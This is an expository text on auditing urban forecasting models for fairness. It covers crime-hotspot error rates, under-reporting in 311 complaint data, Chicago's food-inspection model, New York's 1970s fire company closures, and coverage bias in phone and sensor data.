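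Suppose the model predicts 20 trips for North on some days and 20 for South on others. If actual trips on those days average 22 in North and 30 in South, the gap between the districts is 8 trips. A dispatcher who sends 20 cars to a district whenever its forecast is 20 will leave more people waiting in South.

The comparison needs predicted values that occur in both groups. On the day in the main example, the model predicted 90 and 6, so no comparison is possible. Elzayn and Goldin's summary measure gives most weight to predicted values at which both groups are well represented and none to values found in only one. In a city where demand is very unequal, the summary can be close to zero while the model under-predicts every district in the disadvantaged group. It is best to also check each group's forecasts against its own records.

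### Counting residents in hotspots

A hotspot forecast classifies each district as a hotspot or not, so auditors count correct and incorrect classifications. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction* (Wu and Frias-Martinez, 2024) counts how many residents of each racial group live in correctly and incorrectly classified census tracts.

To apply this to North and South, we divide each into 20 squares with 50 residents per square. The model marks 6 squares in North and 12 in South. The next day, police record crime in 5 of North's squares, 4 of them marked, and in 10 of South's, 8 of them marked. To keep the arithmetic simple, the table treats all residents of each side as one group.

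| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
| Marked, crime recorded (true positive, TP) | 200 residents | 400 residents |
| Marked, no crime recorded (false positive, FP) | 100 | 200 |
| Not marked, crime recorded (false negative, FN) | 50 | 100 |
| Not marked, no crime recorded (true negative, TN) | 650 | 300 |
| Base rate: (TP + FN) ÷ total | 25% | 50% |
| Selection rate: (TP + FP) ÷ total | 30% | 60% |
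| False-positive rate: FP ÷ (FP + TN) | 13% | 40% |
| False-negative rate: FN ÷ (TP + FN) | 20% | 20% |
| Positive predictive value: TP ÷ (TP + FP) | 67% | 67% |

The selection rate is the share of residents whose square the model marks. The false-positive rate is that share among residents of squares without recorded crime. The false-negative rate is the share of residents in squares with recorded crime whose square the model fails to mark. The positive predictive value is the share of residents in marked squares whose square did have a recorded crime. Wu and Frias-Martinez also divide the number of residents in marked tracts by the number in tracts with recorded crime. Here that ratio is 1.2 in both North and South, so the model overpredicts crime equally in the two districts.

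Wu and Frias-Martinez's paper correctly describes the selection rate as the share of a group's population in tracts with a positive prediction, but gives the formula as (TP + FN) ÷ total, which is the base rate. The correct formula is (TP + FP) ÷ total. The base rate depends only on the police records, so in the example it would be 25% and 50% even if the model marked every square or none. One way to check any published table is to see whether the "selection rate" changes from one model to another, because the base rate cannot.

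### Why the measures conflict

In the hotspot example a mark is equally reliable on both sides, and the model misses the same share of residents in squares with crime. Even so, residents of crime-free squares are three times as likely to live under a false alarm in South as in North. Adjusting the model cannot remove this difference while keeping the other two measures equal. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why with an equation that holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

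false-positive rate = [base rate ÷ (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − PPV) ÷ PPV] × (1 − false-negative rate)

With a positive predictive value (PPV) of two-thirds and a false-negative rate of 20% in both districts, the last two factors multiply to 0.4. The first factor is 1 in South and one-third in North, so the false-positive rates are 40% and 13%. If the base rates differ, at least one of the PPV, the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate must differ too, unless the prediction is perfect.

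Chouldechova studied COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high risk. The developer replied that a high rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a score that met the developer's standard could not also have had equal error rates.

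The conflict also affects forecasts that give a probability. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) considers three conditions: the score is calibrated within each group, people with the outcome have the same average score in both groups, and people without the outcome have the same average score in both groups. The paper proves that all three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. All three can hold approximately only if one of those two cases approximately holds.

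Setting a different threshold for each group can nearly equalise their error rates, but it can also leave positive predictions less reliable for one group. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. With a common threshold, the false-positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, and the false-negative rates are 28.2% and 52.6%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.30 changes its false-positive rate to 26.9% and its false-negative rate to 26.6%, close to the first group's. At those rates, a positive prediction is right about 73% of the time in the first group but only 54% in the second. If the score predicted crime, police would be patrolling the second group's streets on weaker evidence.

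Elzayn and Goldin show how much unfairness has to go somewhere. For a yes-or-no outcome and a score that is calibrated over the whole population:

miscalibration between groups + difference in scores between groups at the same outcome = mean squared error × (group's share among cases with the outcome − its share among cases without it)

In the hotspot example, crime occurred in 67% of all marked squares and 14% of all unmarked ones. Using these percentages as scores gives a mean squared error of 0.165. South contains 67% of the squares with crime and 40% of those without, a difference of 0.267, so the right-hand side is 0.044. About half of this comes from the unmarked squares, because crime occurred in 25% of South's unmarked squares and 7% of North's. The rest comes from the higher average score of South's crime-free squares. An adjustment that leaves the squared error unchanged can only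 shift the total from one kind of term to the other, but a more accurate forecast reduces the total. The terms can be positive or negative, so a small total may contain large differences that cancel out.

The proof does not automatically extend to forecasts of counts, such as trips. Elzayn and Goldin constructed an imperfect numerical forecast that met both kinds of condition even though the groups' averages differed, but they also identified circumstances in which the conflict returns. Whether a trip forecast can meet both therefore needs checking in each case.

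The base rates in these equations are rates of recorded crime, so uneven recording can produce the conflict even between districts where crime is equally common.

Smola and Smola (2026) proved in *The Pokémon Theorem* that if two groups' data differ at all, even with equal base rates, a model that passes any finite list of comparisons between them still fails some other comparison. They also showed that when base rates are unequal, a useful but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of equal selection, equal error rates and calibration.

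### Choosing a measure for a decision

When a company sends cars in proportion to a forecast, the signed percentage error is the most useful measure because it approximates a rider's chance of not getting a car. The mean absolute error is also useful because it shows how many more cars the company would need to make up the shortage. For a city choosing sites for new bike stations, predicted demand per resident is more useful, provided the city has reason to think that poor access is reducing use. Calibration matters most when staff act directly on the predicted number, for example by sending one repair crew for every ten predicted faults.

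For hotspots, the choice of error measure depends on what happens to a district once it is marked. Chouldechova notes that a high risk score leads to a stricter penalty in some settings and to help in others. *On Fairness and Calibration* (2017) finds that equalising one error rate between groups while keeping a score calibrated widens the gap in the other error rate. It suggests that the wider gap may be tolerable if the result is that some employees are overpaid, but could be highly problematic in criminal justice.

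The false-positive rate depends on who is in the group as well as on how the model treats them. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that the rate falls when the group gains people who were never at risk of a false alarm, and that worse predictions can sometimes lower it too. If the city redrew South's boundary to take in 500 residents of quiet squares that the model never marks, South's rate would drop from 40% to 20%, but the same 200 people would still live under false alarms. An auditor should therefore report the number of residents along with the rate.

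If a mark on the map brings patrols and stops, the first figures to compare are the 200 residents wrongly marked in South and the 100 in North. If it brings youth workers or better street lighting, the more important figures are the 100 residents in South and 50 in North whose squares had a crime but got neither. The false-negative rate is 20% in both districts, so by that standard the same map treats them alike.

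## Service demand: forecasting from complaints and inspections

A city that forecasts potholes, flooded streets or cold flats usually trains its model on residents' complaints, so the model predicts where people will complain. Many complaints arrive through a 311 system, the non-emergency line or app that residents of North American cities use to report local problems. More than a hundred cities run one, according to *Bias in smart city governance* (Kontokosta and Hong, 2020), and some use the reports to forecast demand for services.

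### Reports and reporting rates

The number of reports from a district is the product of two quantities:

reports = true incidence × reporting rate

Suppose two districts, East and West, each have 100 broken street lights. Residents report 60 of them in East and 30 in West. If a model predicts these reports perfectly and the city assigns crews in proportion to the forecast, East gets twice as many crews as West. An audit that compares the forecast with the reports finds no error in either district, even though both have the same number of broken lights.

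The city could correct the forecast by division if it knew the reporting rates, since 60 ÷ 0.6 and 30 ÷ 0.3 both give 100, but it cannot work out those rates from the reports alone. Thirty reports could come from 100 broken lights at a rate of 0.3, from 50 at 0.6, or from 30 at 1. *Graph-Based Prediction Models for Data Debiasing* (2025) describes this as a problem of identifiability, because many combinations of true count and reporting probability fit the same recorded count. A wrong guess can also do damage, especially when the rate is low. If the city puts West's rate at 0.2 instead of 0.3, it will estimate 150 broken lights there rather than 100 and send too many crews.

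Recorded crime has the same structure, and so do usage figures such as the library loans that *Proxy-Guided Measurement Calibration* (2026) discusses. Researchers need either a further assumption or a second source of data to separate true incidence from reporting.

### Duplicate reports of the same incident

Several people often report the same fallen branch, and the number of repeat reports shows how readily people in the area report. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, built a method on this. The first report establishes that an incident exists. The researchers then count further reports until the city inspects or repairs the problem, or until 100 days have passed. They assume that people report independently of one another and at a steady average speed, which statisticians call a Poisson process. Then:

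reports per day = further reports ÷ days observed

average delay before the first report = 1 ÷ reports per day

If a city follows ten broken branches for 20 days each after the first report and receives ten further reports in all, the reporting rate is 10 ÷ 200, or 0.05 reports per branch per day. A broken branch therefore goes unreported for 20 days on average.

This speed and the length of time a defect lasts together determine the reporting rate in the example above. If a defect lasts *T* days and people report it at a speed of λ per day, the chance that anyone reports it is 1 − e^(−λ*T*). For street lights that stay broken for 20 days, a reporting rate of 60% corresponds to 0.046 reports a day and a rate of 30% to 0.018. If the lights stayed broken for 100 days, residents would eventually report 99% of them in East and 83% in West. The counts would then look similar, and most of the inequality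 would be in how long the lights were broken before anyone reported them.

Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about New York's street trees, made between mid-2017 and mid-2020. They estimated that a hazardous tree in poor condition is first reported after 2.2 days in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. For problems with roots, sewers or pavements, the estimates were 111 and 221 days. Reporting speed differed by up to a factor of three between census tracts, even for similar problems.

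Reporting was faster in tracts with more white residents, more graduates, higher incomes and denser populations, but these associations are modest. Each increase of one standard deviation in the white share of the population was associated with about 6% faster reporting, and the same increase in the Black share with about 4% slower reporting. A tract's racial make-up is therefore a poor guide to its reporting speed, since even two tracts four standard deviations apart in their white share would differ by only about 26%, far less than a factor of three.

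Counting reports per tree would not have identified the tracts with slow reporting either. Tracts with faster reporting had slightly fewer recorded incidents per tree, possibly because their trees were in better condition.

In Chicago, Liu and colleagues examined more than 900,000 reports to the transport and water departments. They again found large differences between areas. Reporting was faster in denser areas and slower where more residents were Black, but some other demographic associations differed from those in New York.

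Delays come from the city's response as well as from slow reporting. For the most dangerous tree problems, the median time from start to repair was under 2 days in Manhattan and about 14 days in Queens. Bronx residents reported such problems quickly, but the city was slow to resolve them. Correcting a forecast for under-reporting would do little for the Bronx if the city kept responding at the same speed.

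The method works for problems that many strangers pass in the street. It does not suit private problems such as bedbugs, because the people affected are likely to talk to each other, so their reports are not independent. The city must also log duplicates and be able to remove repeat calls from the same person. If a community group clears a branch without telling the city, the researchers keep counting days on which nobody could have reported it, so the area appears slower to report than it is.

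The simple Poisson model also fitted the tree data poorly. To improve the fit, the researchers added a group of incidents that receive no further reports, which they estimated at 66% of the total. They calculated delays from the steady reporting rate alone, so actual delays could be longer.

### Flood reports from neighbouring tracts

A storm that floods one street usually floods those around it. Agostini, Pierson and Garg (2024), in *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing*, used this to estimate which of New York's census tracts had flooded without anyone reporting it. They borrowed the Ising model from physics, which gives the probability that a tract flooded from the state of its neighbours:

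probability of flooding = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2(*a* + *b* × *s*)))

Here *s* is the number of flooded neighbours minus the number of dry ones, *a* sets how common flooding is, and *b* sets how closely neighbours resemble each other. For Hurricane Ida in 2021, the researchers estimated *b* at 0.15. At that value, and with *a* set to zero for simplicity, a tract with six neighbours has an 86% probability of flooding if all six flooded and a 14% probability if all six stayed dry.

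The model then adjusts this probability according to whether anyone in the tract reported a flood. Suppose all six neighbours flooded but nobody in the tract reported anything. If residents report 90% of floods, the probability that the tract flooded falls from 86% to 38%. If they report only 10%, it falls to 84%, because a missing report is weak evidence where people rarely report. Estimated reporting rates across New York ranged from about 10% to 90%.

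Agostini and colleagues combined data from three storms and estimated that the average reporting rate for white residents was 24% higher than for Black residents, 18% higher than for Hispanic residents and 12% higher than for Asian residents. These figures are averages of tract-level rates, weighted by who lives in each tract, and do not come from observing individual callers. Reporting was also more common where more people owned their homes.

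Nobody had a complete record of the floods, so the researchers tested the model on later reports. They fitted it to reports from about the first four hours after Ida began and predicted which other tracts would have reports in the following days. The test score, AUC, is the chance that the model ranks a tract with a later report above one without, and guessing gives 0.5. The model scored 0.680, against 0.647 for a simple count of neighbouring reports. A version that gave every tract the same reporting rate scored 0.682, so modelling demographic differences in reporting did not improve this score.

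Those differences did change who would get help. The researchers used each version to choose 100 tracts with no reports for inspection, and the residents of the tracts chosen using varying rates better matched the population by race and education. This is largely because the estimated reporting rates in that version were lower in non-white tracts, which raised the estimated chance of unreported floods there. The closer match does not prove that the chosen tracts had flooded.

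The method also depends on all reports being true and on floods spreading across tract borders as modelled. The spread may differ because a blocked drain can flood a single street, and adjoining tracts can lie at different heights. In a segregated city, tracts with low reporting rates are often next to each other. A whole group may flood without a single report, leaving the model with no neighbouring reports from which to infer the flood.

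### Heating complaints: building traits and resident traits

Neither method suits a broken boiler, which affects one building and which its tenants may discuss among themselves. For heating and hot water, Boxer, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Reporting Bias in 311 Complaint Data*, assumed instead that a building's physical traits determine whether it has a problem, while its neighbourhood's social traits determine whether residents call. They studied more than 1.6 million New York complaints from eight heating seasons. If each flat in a building with a problem has the same chance *p* of calling, and flats decide independently, then:

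chance of at least one call = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(number of flats)

In the fitted model, *p* is about 8% per season for a neighbourhood with average traits. A building there with a heating problem has a 21% chance of producing a call if it has three flats and a 98% chance if it has 50. Low counts from an area of small houses may therefore reflect the size of the buildings rather than the residents' race or income.

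Older, deeper buildings without basements were more likely to have problems. Residents were less likely to call if their neighbourhood had more elderly people, more households with children, higher rents, or more speakers of Asian languages with limited English. One block group in Staten Island contained just three large buildings, all reserved for elderly residents, and their 265 flats produced 12 calls in eight seasons.

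Race had the strongest association with calling. Residents of neighbourhoods with a larger Black population were more likely to call, the opposite of the pattern in the studies of trees and floods. Boxer and colleagues found the same result in a second analysis of buildings with at least one call, which compared buildings of similar size whose problems had lasted about as long. They did not conclude that Black New Yorkers report problems more readily, because Black residents often live in larger buildings with lower rents and more frequent problems.

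Landlord neglect is another possible explanation. If landlords neglect buildings in Black neighbourhoods more than the buildings' age and shape would suggest, the model will attribute the extra calls to the residents. The second analysis only partly solves this, because it estimates how long a problem lasted from the dates of the calls. False calls, or a fault confined to one flat, would also distort the results.

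Kontokosta, Hong and Korsberg (2017) had earlier studied the same kind of complaint and reached nearly opposite conclusions about rent and age. In *Equity in 311 Reporting*, they trained a model on past heating violations and looked for buildings where it predicted a violation but nobody complained. These buildings were in areas with lower rents, fewer elderly residents and fewer white residents than the areas where people complained but the model predicted no violation.

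The later study's design suits the question better. New York's inspectors mostly visit a building after a complaint, so violation records miss many buildings where nobody complains. The earlier model also flagged 19,317 buildings without complaints, although inspectors had issued violations to only about 7,200 buildings in the three seasons used to train it. Some of the flagged buildings may have had hidden problems, but many were probably false alarms.

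### Complaints and measured street condition in Kansas City

Kansas City, Missouri, offered something the New York heating studies lacked, a direct measurement of the problem. City staff had scored 29,884 street segments from 0 (in need of rebuilding) to 100 (newly paved). Kontokosta and Hong divided the city into squares 500 metres wide and worked out how many street complaints each square should have produced between 2014 and 2017:

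expected complaints = (100 − street score) ÷ 100 × citywide average × street length × number of properties

The citywide average is the number of complaints per mile of street per property. In 407 squares, residents under-reported, meaning they made fewer complaints than expected. The population of these squares was on average 55% Black and 34% white, with a median income of about $35,600. In the 583 squares where residents over-reported, the population was 11% Black and 80% white, with a median income of about $76,800.

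The average street score was 68 in the over-reporting squares and 20 to 25 points lower in the others. Part of this difference follows from the method, because poor streets raise a square's expected number of complaints and so make it more likely to count as under-reporting. The scores also date from 2018, after the complaints, so the city may have repaired streets in the areas that complained most. However, a separate survey supports the finding. Residents of the under-reporting squares rated street maintenance at 2.15 out of 5, compared with 2.91 in the over-reporting squares.

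When these residents used the system, they complained mainly about public safety, especially the condition of properties. Residents of over-reporting areas complained more about pavements, rubbish and trees. Kontokosta and Hong suggest that people who face many serious problems report those first. A reporting rate measured for potholes may therefore be wrong for dangerous buildings on the same street.

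The median time to repair a pothole after a complaint was four days in both groups. The inequality arose before the complaint reached the city. To see how it could affect repairs, the researchers divided about 1,665 expected pothole repairs among neighbourhoods in three ways.

| Basis for sharing out repairs | Poorest quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Richest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
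| Number of complaints | 413 | 453 | 397 | 401 |
| Measured street condition | 543 | 425 | 378 | 319 |
| Complaints adjusted for under-reporting | 626 | 395 | 323 | 320 |

Allocating repairs by complaints gives the poorest quarter 25% of them, and allocating by street condition gives it 33%. Allocating by adjusted complaints gives it 38%, about 15% more repairs than allocating by street condition does. The adjustment may go too far because it assumes that complaints rise in proportion to damage, whereas people may ignore minor cracks and complain only about holes.

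### Reports combined with inspections

Few problems have a citywide survey like Kansas City's street scores. To make up for limited inspection data, *Urban Incident Prediction with Graph Neural Networks* (Balachandar, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) combines 9.6 million New York complaints about 139 types of problem with 1.04 million inspection ratings. The ratings cover only five of those types: streets, parks, rodents, food businesses and consumer complaints.

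The graph network learns an embedding for each census tract, using information from adjoining tracts, and another for each type of problem. It multiplies the two to predict the condition that an inspector would find. A second formula then predicts the chance of a report from that condition and the tract's demographic make-up. Inspectors have rated five types of problem, and for these the model can learn how often residents report a problem in a given condition. For the other 134 types, it uses the average reporting pattern of those five.

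Inspections made in response to complaints would reintroduce the reporting bias. The city's rodent inspection data do not show why an inspector visited a building, so Balachandar and colleagues kept only inspections from weeks when inspectors also visited many other buildings in the same tract, a sign of a scheduled sweep.

They trained the model on 18 months of data at a time and tested it on the following six months. Its predicted ratings had a correlation of 0.53 with the actual ratings, compared with 0.10 for a version trained only on complaints. The actual complaints in the test periods had a correlation of 0.018 with the ratings, so even a perfect forecast of complaints would hardly have helped the city identify the places in the worst condition.

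The inspections contributed most of the accuracy. Complaints noticeably improved accuracy only for rodents, and only when the researchers removed many of the inspection ratings. Adding complaints to the model may not be worth the effort for a problem that inspectors already rate often.

Among places in the same condition, residents reported more problems where population density, incomes, education levels and the white share of the population were higher. Areas with more renters also reported more, as they did for street trees, but Agostini and colleagues found that they reported fewer floods. Heating complaints also showed a different racial pattern from tree complaints. Both differences are reasons to doubt the model's use of average reporting patterns for 134 types of problem that nobody had inspected.

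The model also treats inspection ratings as unbiased. If inspectors differ in what they record, the ratings, like complaints, depend on reporting rates as well as actual conditions.

### Chicago's food-inspection forecasts

In 2015 Chicago's health department began using a model to help decide which restaurants to inspect first. The model predicts whether an inspector will find a critical violation, such as food kept at an unsafe temperature. The city's inspectors differed widely in how often they found one. Every restaurant still gets its routine inspection, so the forecast affects only the order. The city published the code and data, so outside researchers could examine them.

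*Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic, 2019) was the first independent review of the model. The city had trained it on 17,075 inspections, using 16 inputs. Some described the restaurant, such as its past violations and the time since its last inspection. Others described its surroundings, including nearby burglaries and sanitation complaints. The remaining six showed which group of inspectors was involved, because the city had sorted inspectors into six groups, named after colours, to protect their identities. Inspectors in the purple group found critical violations in 41% of their inspections, and those in the brown group in 2.4%.

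The inspector groups had more influence on the forecast than anything about the restaurant. In the model, changing the inspector from the brown group to the purple group multiplies the odds of a critical violation by about 17, while a critical violation at the last inspection multiplies them by only 1.5. In a two-month test with 1,637 inspections, the model placed all 99 restaurants linked to purple inspectors among the first 234. Inspectors found critical violations in 43 of the 99. The other 56 moved up the list even though inspectors found no critical violation.

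A high violation rate could mean strict inspectors or dirty restaurants. *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2021) compared restaurants inspected by more than one group and concluded that the inspectors accounted for the difference in rates. The model had therefore learned where inspectors record violations, just as a model trained on complaints learns where people complain.

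Inspectors worked in limited parts of the city, so differences in their habits appeared as differences between areas. Purple inspectors worked mostly in the north and centre, while brown inspectors worked more in the north-west and south-west. Singh and colleagues simulated the forecast schedule over 16 two-month periods. Inspectors would have found violations sooner than average in four of the city's nine regions, and at least ten days later than average in two. Under the schedule inspectors actually followed, all nine regions were close to the average.

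When the researchers grouped residents by race and income, they found only small effects. They could not tell whether the schedule treated these groups fairly or their method was too crude to detect unfairness. The method linked each restaurant to the people living nearby, but many customers live elsewhere. The study provides good evidence of unequal service between regions, but not of racial disparity.

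Retraining the model without the inspector groups narrowed the gaps between inspectors but did not clearly narrow those between regions, probably because other inputs were correlated with the groups. It worked better for each group of inspectors to keep its usual number of daily visits and use the forecast only to order its own list. This made the differences between groups negligible and shrank the regional gaps, but inspectors found violations more slowly on average than under the original forecast.

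In the city's simulation, inspectors found violations about seven days earlier on average, partly because the purple inspectors' visits came first. Those inspectors can make only so many visits a day, and the other inspectors would have had to wait, so some of that gain may have been unattainable in practice. Singh and colleagues warn that such gains may be illusory.

The department's later records do not show whether the model worked. If it had led inspectors to violations sooner, they should have found fewer on visits prompted by customers' complaints. But Kannan and colleagues found that inspectors found violations at a higher rate after 2015, on both these visits and routine ones. Department staff said that changes to the inspection programme could explain the increase.

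### New York's fire companies

Critics say an earlier model helped take fire protection away from neighbourhoods that were burning. In 1968 the New York City Fire Department and the New York City-Rand Institute, a research group linked to the Rand Corporation, began a joint project in response to soaring demand. In *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, Ignall, Kolesar and colleagues (1975) explain that the project set out to determine how many companies the city needed and where, and how many to send to an alarm of unknown severity. They report that in November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 companies and permanently moved seven others.

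Further cuts brought the total to 35 companies between 1972 and 1975, according to Fire Engineering (2012), a trade magazine, which adds that the city also reduced the crews on its remaining engines and ladder trucks. The magazine cites Rodrick and Deborah Wallace, the project's most persistent critics, who found that the city had generally removed companies from areas with many fires. These were Black and Latino neighbourhoods, according to *The Fires Next Time*, a fiercely critical book review in New Politics. The review also reports that one part of the South Bronx had 836 buildings in 1970 and nine in 1980.

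Wallace and Wallace argue in *Urban Fire as an Unstabilized Parasite* (1983) that cuts recommended by Rand started an epidemic of fires that spread from one area to the next. Their main case is an outbreak in Bushwick, Brooklyn, between 1976 and 1978. *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, an article from Verso Books, which published their later book, also blames recommendations by the federal housing department. The modellers rejected the criticism and complained in *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*, published in *Management Science*, that the Wallaces were repeating allegations they had made for more than three years.

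Joe Flood's book *The Fires* gives a larger role to the fire chief, John O'Hagan, who in Flood's account deliberately left poor neighbourhoods short of firefighters, relying on faulty information from Rand. In a detailed rebuttal, Catherine O'Hagan Wolfe calls the book's facts false or misleading and its thesis unsupportable.

How the department chose companies for closure matters to this dispute. *Why the Bronx Burned in the 1970s*, a thread on the forum MetaFilter, quotes a passage linked to Flood that describes a list of companies that made the fewest runs and whose closure would add least to predicted response times. Senior officers then reportedly took companies they considered more important than the data indicated, such as those near a large hospital, off the list and substituted others. If this second-hand account is right, the model produced a shortlist and people made the final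 choice.

A rule based on predicted response time can work against a district with many fires even if it uses no data on race. Suppose two fire companies are close together in a busy district and a third is alone in a quiet one. Closing one of the pair adds less to the predicted response time than closing the third, because the other company is nearby. But the busy district may have two companies because it often has two fires at once. If the calculation assumes that the nearest company is always free, it will underestimate the harm of closing one of them. Counting runs should partly guard against this mistake, so the Wallaces' finding is harder to explain by the rule alone.

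The timing also limits how much the closures can explain. Demand on the department was already rising sharply in 1968, four years before the closures of November 1972, and the South Bronx figures start in 1970. The closures may still have allowed fires to spread further and destroy more homes. To estimate how much, researchers would have to compare neighbourhoods that lost a fire company with neighbourhoods that kept theirs and had similar housing and numbers of fires beforehand.

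## Mobility: forecasting from phones, trips and sensors

Mobility records build up automatically as phones report their positions, roadside sensors count traffic and companies log completed trips, whereas complaint records include only residents who decide to complain. Mobility records still miss people. Some people carry no phone or share no location data, most streets have no sensor, and company logs omit trips that people give up on while waiting for a car.

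### Phone panels

Companies that sell movement data collect it from weather, navigation and other apps whose users have agreed to share their location. The phones that supply a company's data are called its panel. The American company SafeGraph had a panel of about 47 million devices and published hourly counts of visits to more than 6 million shops, schools, parks and other places. It gave away much of this data during the COVID-19 pandemic, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the California governor's office and several large cities used it.

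SafeGraph concluded that its panel sampled demographic groups well. The company did not know its users' race or income, so it gave each phone the census make-up of the neighbourhood where it spent most nights, and compared the national totals with the census. Coston, Lu and colleagues (2020) objected in *Leveraging Administrative Data for Bias Audits* that national totals can hide large local errors. Some neighbourhoods had four times as many devices as residents. SafeGraph had also checked only one characteristic at a time. Non-white Americans are younger on average, so if a panel under-represents both older people and non-white people, each gap partly masks the other.

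### SafeGraph counts and voter turnout

To measure a panel's coverage of a place, an auditor has to know how many people really went there and who they were. Elections supply both facts. Coston and colleagues used voter files from North Carolina's 2018 general election, which list who voted in person on the day, with their age and race. They matched 539,607 voters to 558 polling places in SafeGraph's data. Many polling places are churches or community centres with other visitors, so the researchers subtracted the usual traffic:

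coverage = (devices on election day − average of the day before and the day after) ÷ voters

If a community centre had 15 devices on Monday, 50 on election day and 25 on Wednesday, and 1,000 people voted there, its coverage was (50 − 20) ÷ 1,000, or 3%, where 20 is the average of the Monday and Wednesday counts.

The number of extra devices was only loosely correlated with turnout (rank correlation 0.38). Polling places with 20 extra devices had anywhere from about 300 to 2,300 voters. A forecast for a single building based on these data would be poor even if the panel had no demographic bias.

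Coverage was lower where more of the voters were over 65 (a rank correlation of −0.14) and where more were non-white (−0.11). Both correlations are weak, and differences between the buildings rather than the voters could explain them, so the researchers repeated the calculation for 40 ordinary weekdays, when the same buildings were open but nobody was voting. Neither correlation was as negative on any of those days as on election day.

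Even weak correlations can redirect a lot of supplies. Coston and colleagues imagined a health department that distributes masks in proportion to SafeGraph's counts, and compared the result with an allocation based on the actual number of voters. They split the polling places at the median share of voters over 65 and at the median non-white share.

| Polling places | Share by voters | Share by SafeGraph | Difference |
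|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, more white | 25% | 33% | +33% |
| Younger, more non-white | 35% | 33% | −5% |
| Older, more white | 18% | 19% | +9% |
| Older, more non-white | 21% | 13% | −37% |

Nearly all of the shortage was in places whose voters were both older and more often non-white. An audit of age alone or race alone would have understated it.

The audit examines polling places, so it does not show that any individual older or non-white voter was less likely to be in the panel. The researchers had 21% of the state's polling places left after dropping schools, where ordinary traffic varied too much, and places they could not match with confidence. The result would also mislead if older people tend to leave their phones at home when they vote but carry them at other times. Repeating the test elsewhere takes a lot of manual work because each jurisdiction keeps its own list of polling places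 and names its precincts differently.

### Differences between panels

North Carolina's pattern does not hold everywhere. Cabrera, Rowe and colleagues (2026), in *One country, multiple portraits*, compared data from Facebook and from Veraset, a company that pools data from many apps, with the census in all 2,478 Mexican municipalities. Veraset's coverage was better in larger, richer and better-connected places. It was about 27% higher on average in a municipality with twice the population, whereas Facebook's coverage hardly changed with size. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when coverage is perfectly even, was 0.28 for Veraset and 0.12 for Facebook.

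Veraset's gaps were also more spatially clustered than Facebook's (Moran's I of 0.62 versus 0.28). A spatio-temporal model that uses data from nearby districts cannot correct these gaps if the nearby data are sparse for the same reason.

*Correcting socioeconomic bias in mobile phone mobility estimates* (2026) found that a set of phone-network records from Santiago, Chile, under-represented the rich. The highest of five socioeconomic groups made up 31.1% of the population but only 14.4% of the users. This group also travelled furthest from home, so a simple average over the users understates how far the city's residents travel. *The scales of urban mobility shape socioeconomic mixing* (2026) found roughly the same number of people per device in poor and rich neighbourhoods of nine English, French and German cities. *Planning for isolation* (2026), a study of Brasília, found somewhat more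 devices per head in richer tracts and fewer in tracts with larger non-white populations. More than a quarter of the populated tracts there had no device.

A city that buys phone data therefore has to check the particular panel it is buying, which is not always possible. *Human mobility shapes how urban policy effects spread across cities* (2026) used panels from Cuebiq and Placer.ai. The researchers found a correlation of 0.75 between the number of Cuebiq devices and the number of residents across census tracts in the Boston and New York areas. With the Placer.ai panel, they had to rely on the company's own correction, whose details are secret.

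Even the 0.75 correlation between device counts and population does not show that the panel covers rich and poor tracts equally. If a panel included one in ten residents of rich tracts and one in twenty residents of poor tracts, device counts would still rise with population, and the correlation could be high. To check for unequal coverage, an auditor needs the number of people per device, broken down by income and race.

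Some phones also send far more data than others, so counting devices is not enough. *Data Bias in Human Mobility is a Universal Phenomenon* (2025) calls this "data production bias". A phone that reports its position twice a day will miss a short bus trip that another phone would record in full. Cabrera and colleagues note that the multi-app data may exclude phones that report so rarely, because the method for locating homes needs enough signals at night.

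### Sensor placement

Most cities count traffic on a small fraction of their streets and estimate the rest. Kaiser (2026), in *Sensor Placement for Urban Traffic Interpolation*, reports 34 existing sensors in Berlin and 8 in Manhattan. Authorities often put sensors on busy streets or near planned investments, which makes sense for managing those sites but gives a poor sample of the city's streets.

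Kaiser simulated other layouts, using bicycle rides logged in the Strava app for Berlin and taxi trips for Manhattan. A model received counts only from the chosen sites and estimated traffic on the other streets. The best results came from spreading sensors evenly over the map, or from adding each new one where it would most reduce the model's uncertainty. With ten sensors, these strategies cut the mean absolute error by more than 60% in Berlin and 70% in Manhattan compared with the alternatives.

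Those gains are averages over streets, so they may not reach poor districts. The test data also have gaps. Strava counts have a correlation of 0.61 with total cycling, and a layout that reconstructs Strava rides well could neglect streets used mainly by cyclists who don't use the app.

Research on sensor coverage by race and income has concentrated on cheap environmental sensors, many of which households buy. In *Low-cost sensor desert and equity across US cities*, Zhai, Bai and colleagues (2026) found more of these sensors in high-income and white neighbourhoods, while communities vulnerable to air pollution and heat often lacked adequate coverage. Residents of the better-covered neighbourhoods were also more likely to visit other places that had sensors. But a higher share of the sensors in the better-covered neighbourhoods was invalid, so a simple count overstates their advantage in coverage.

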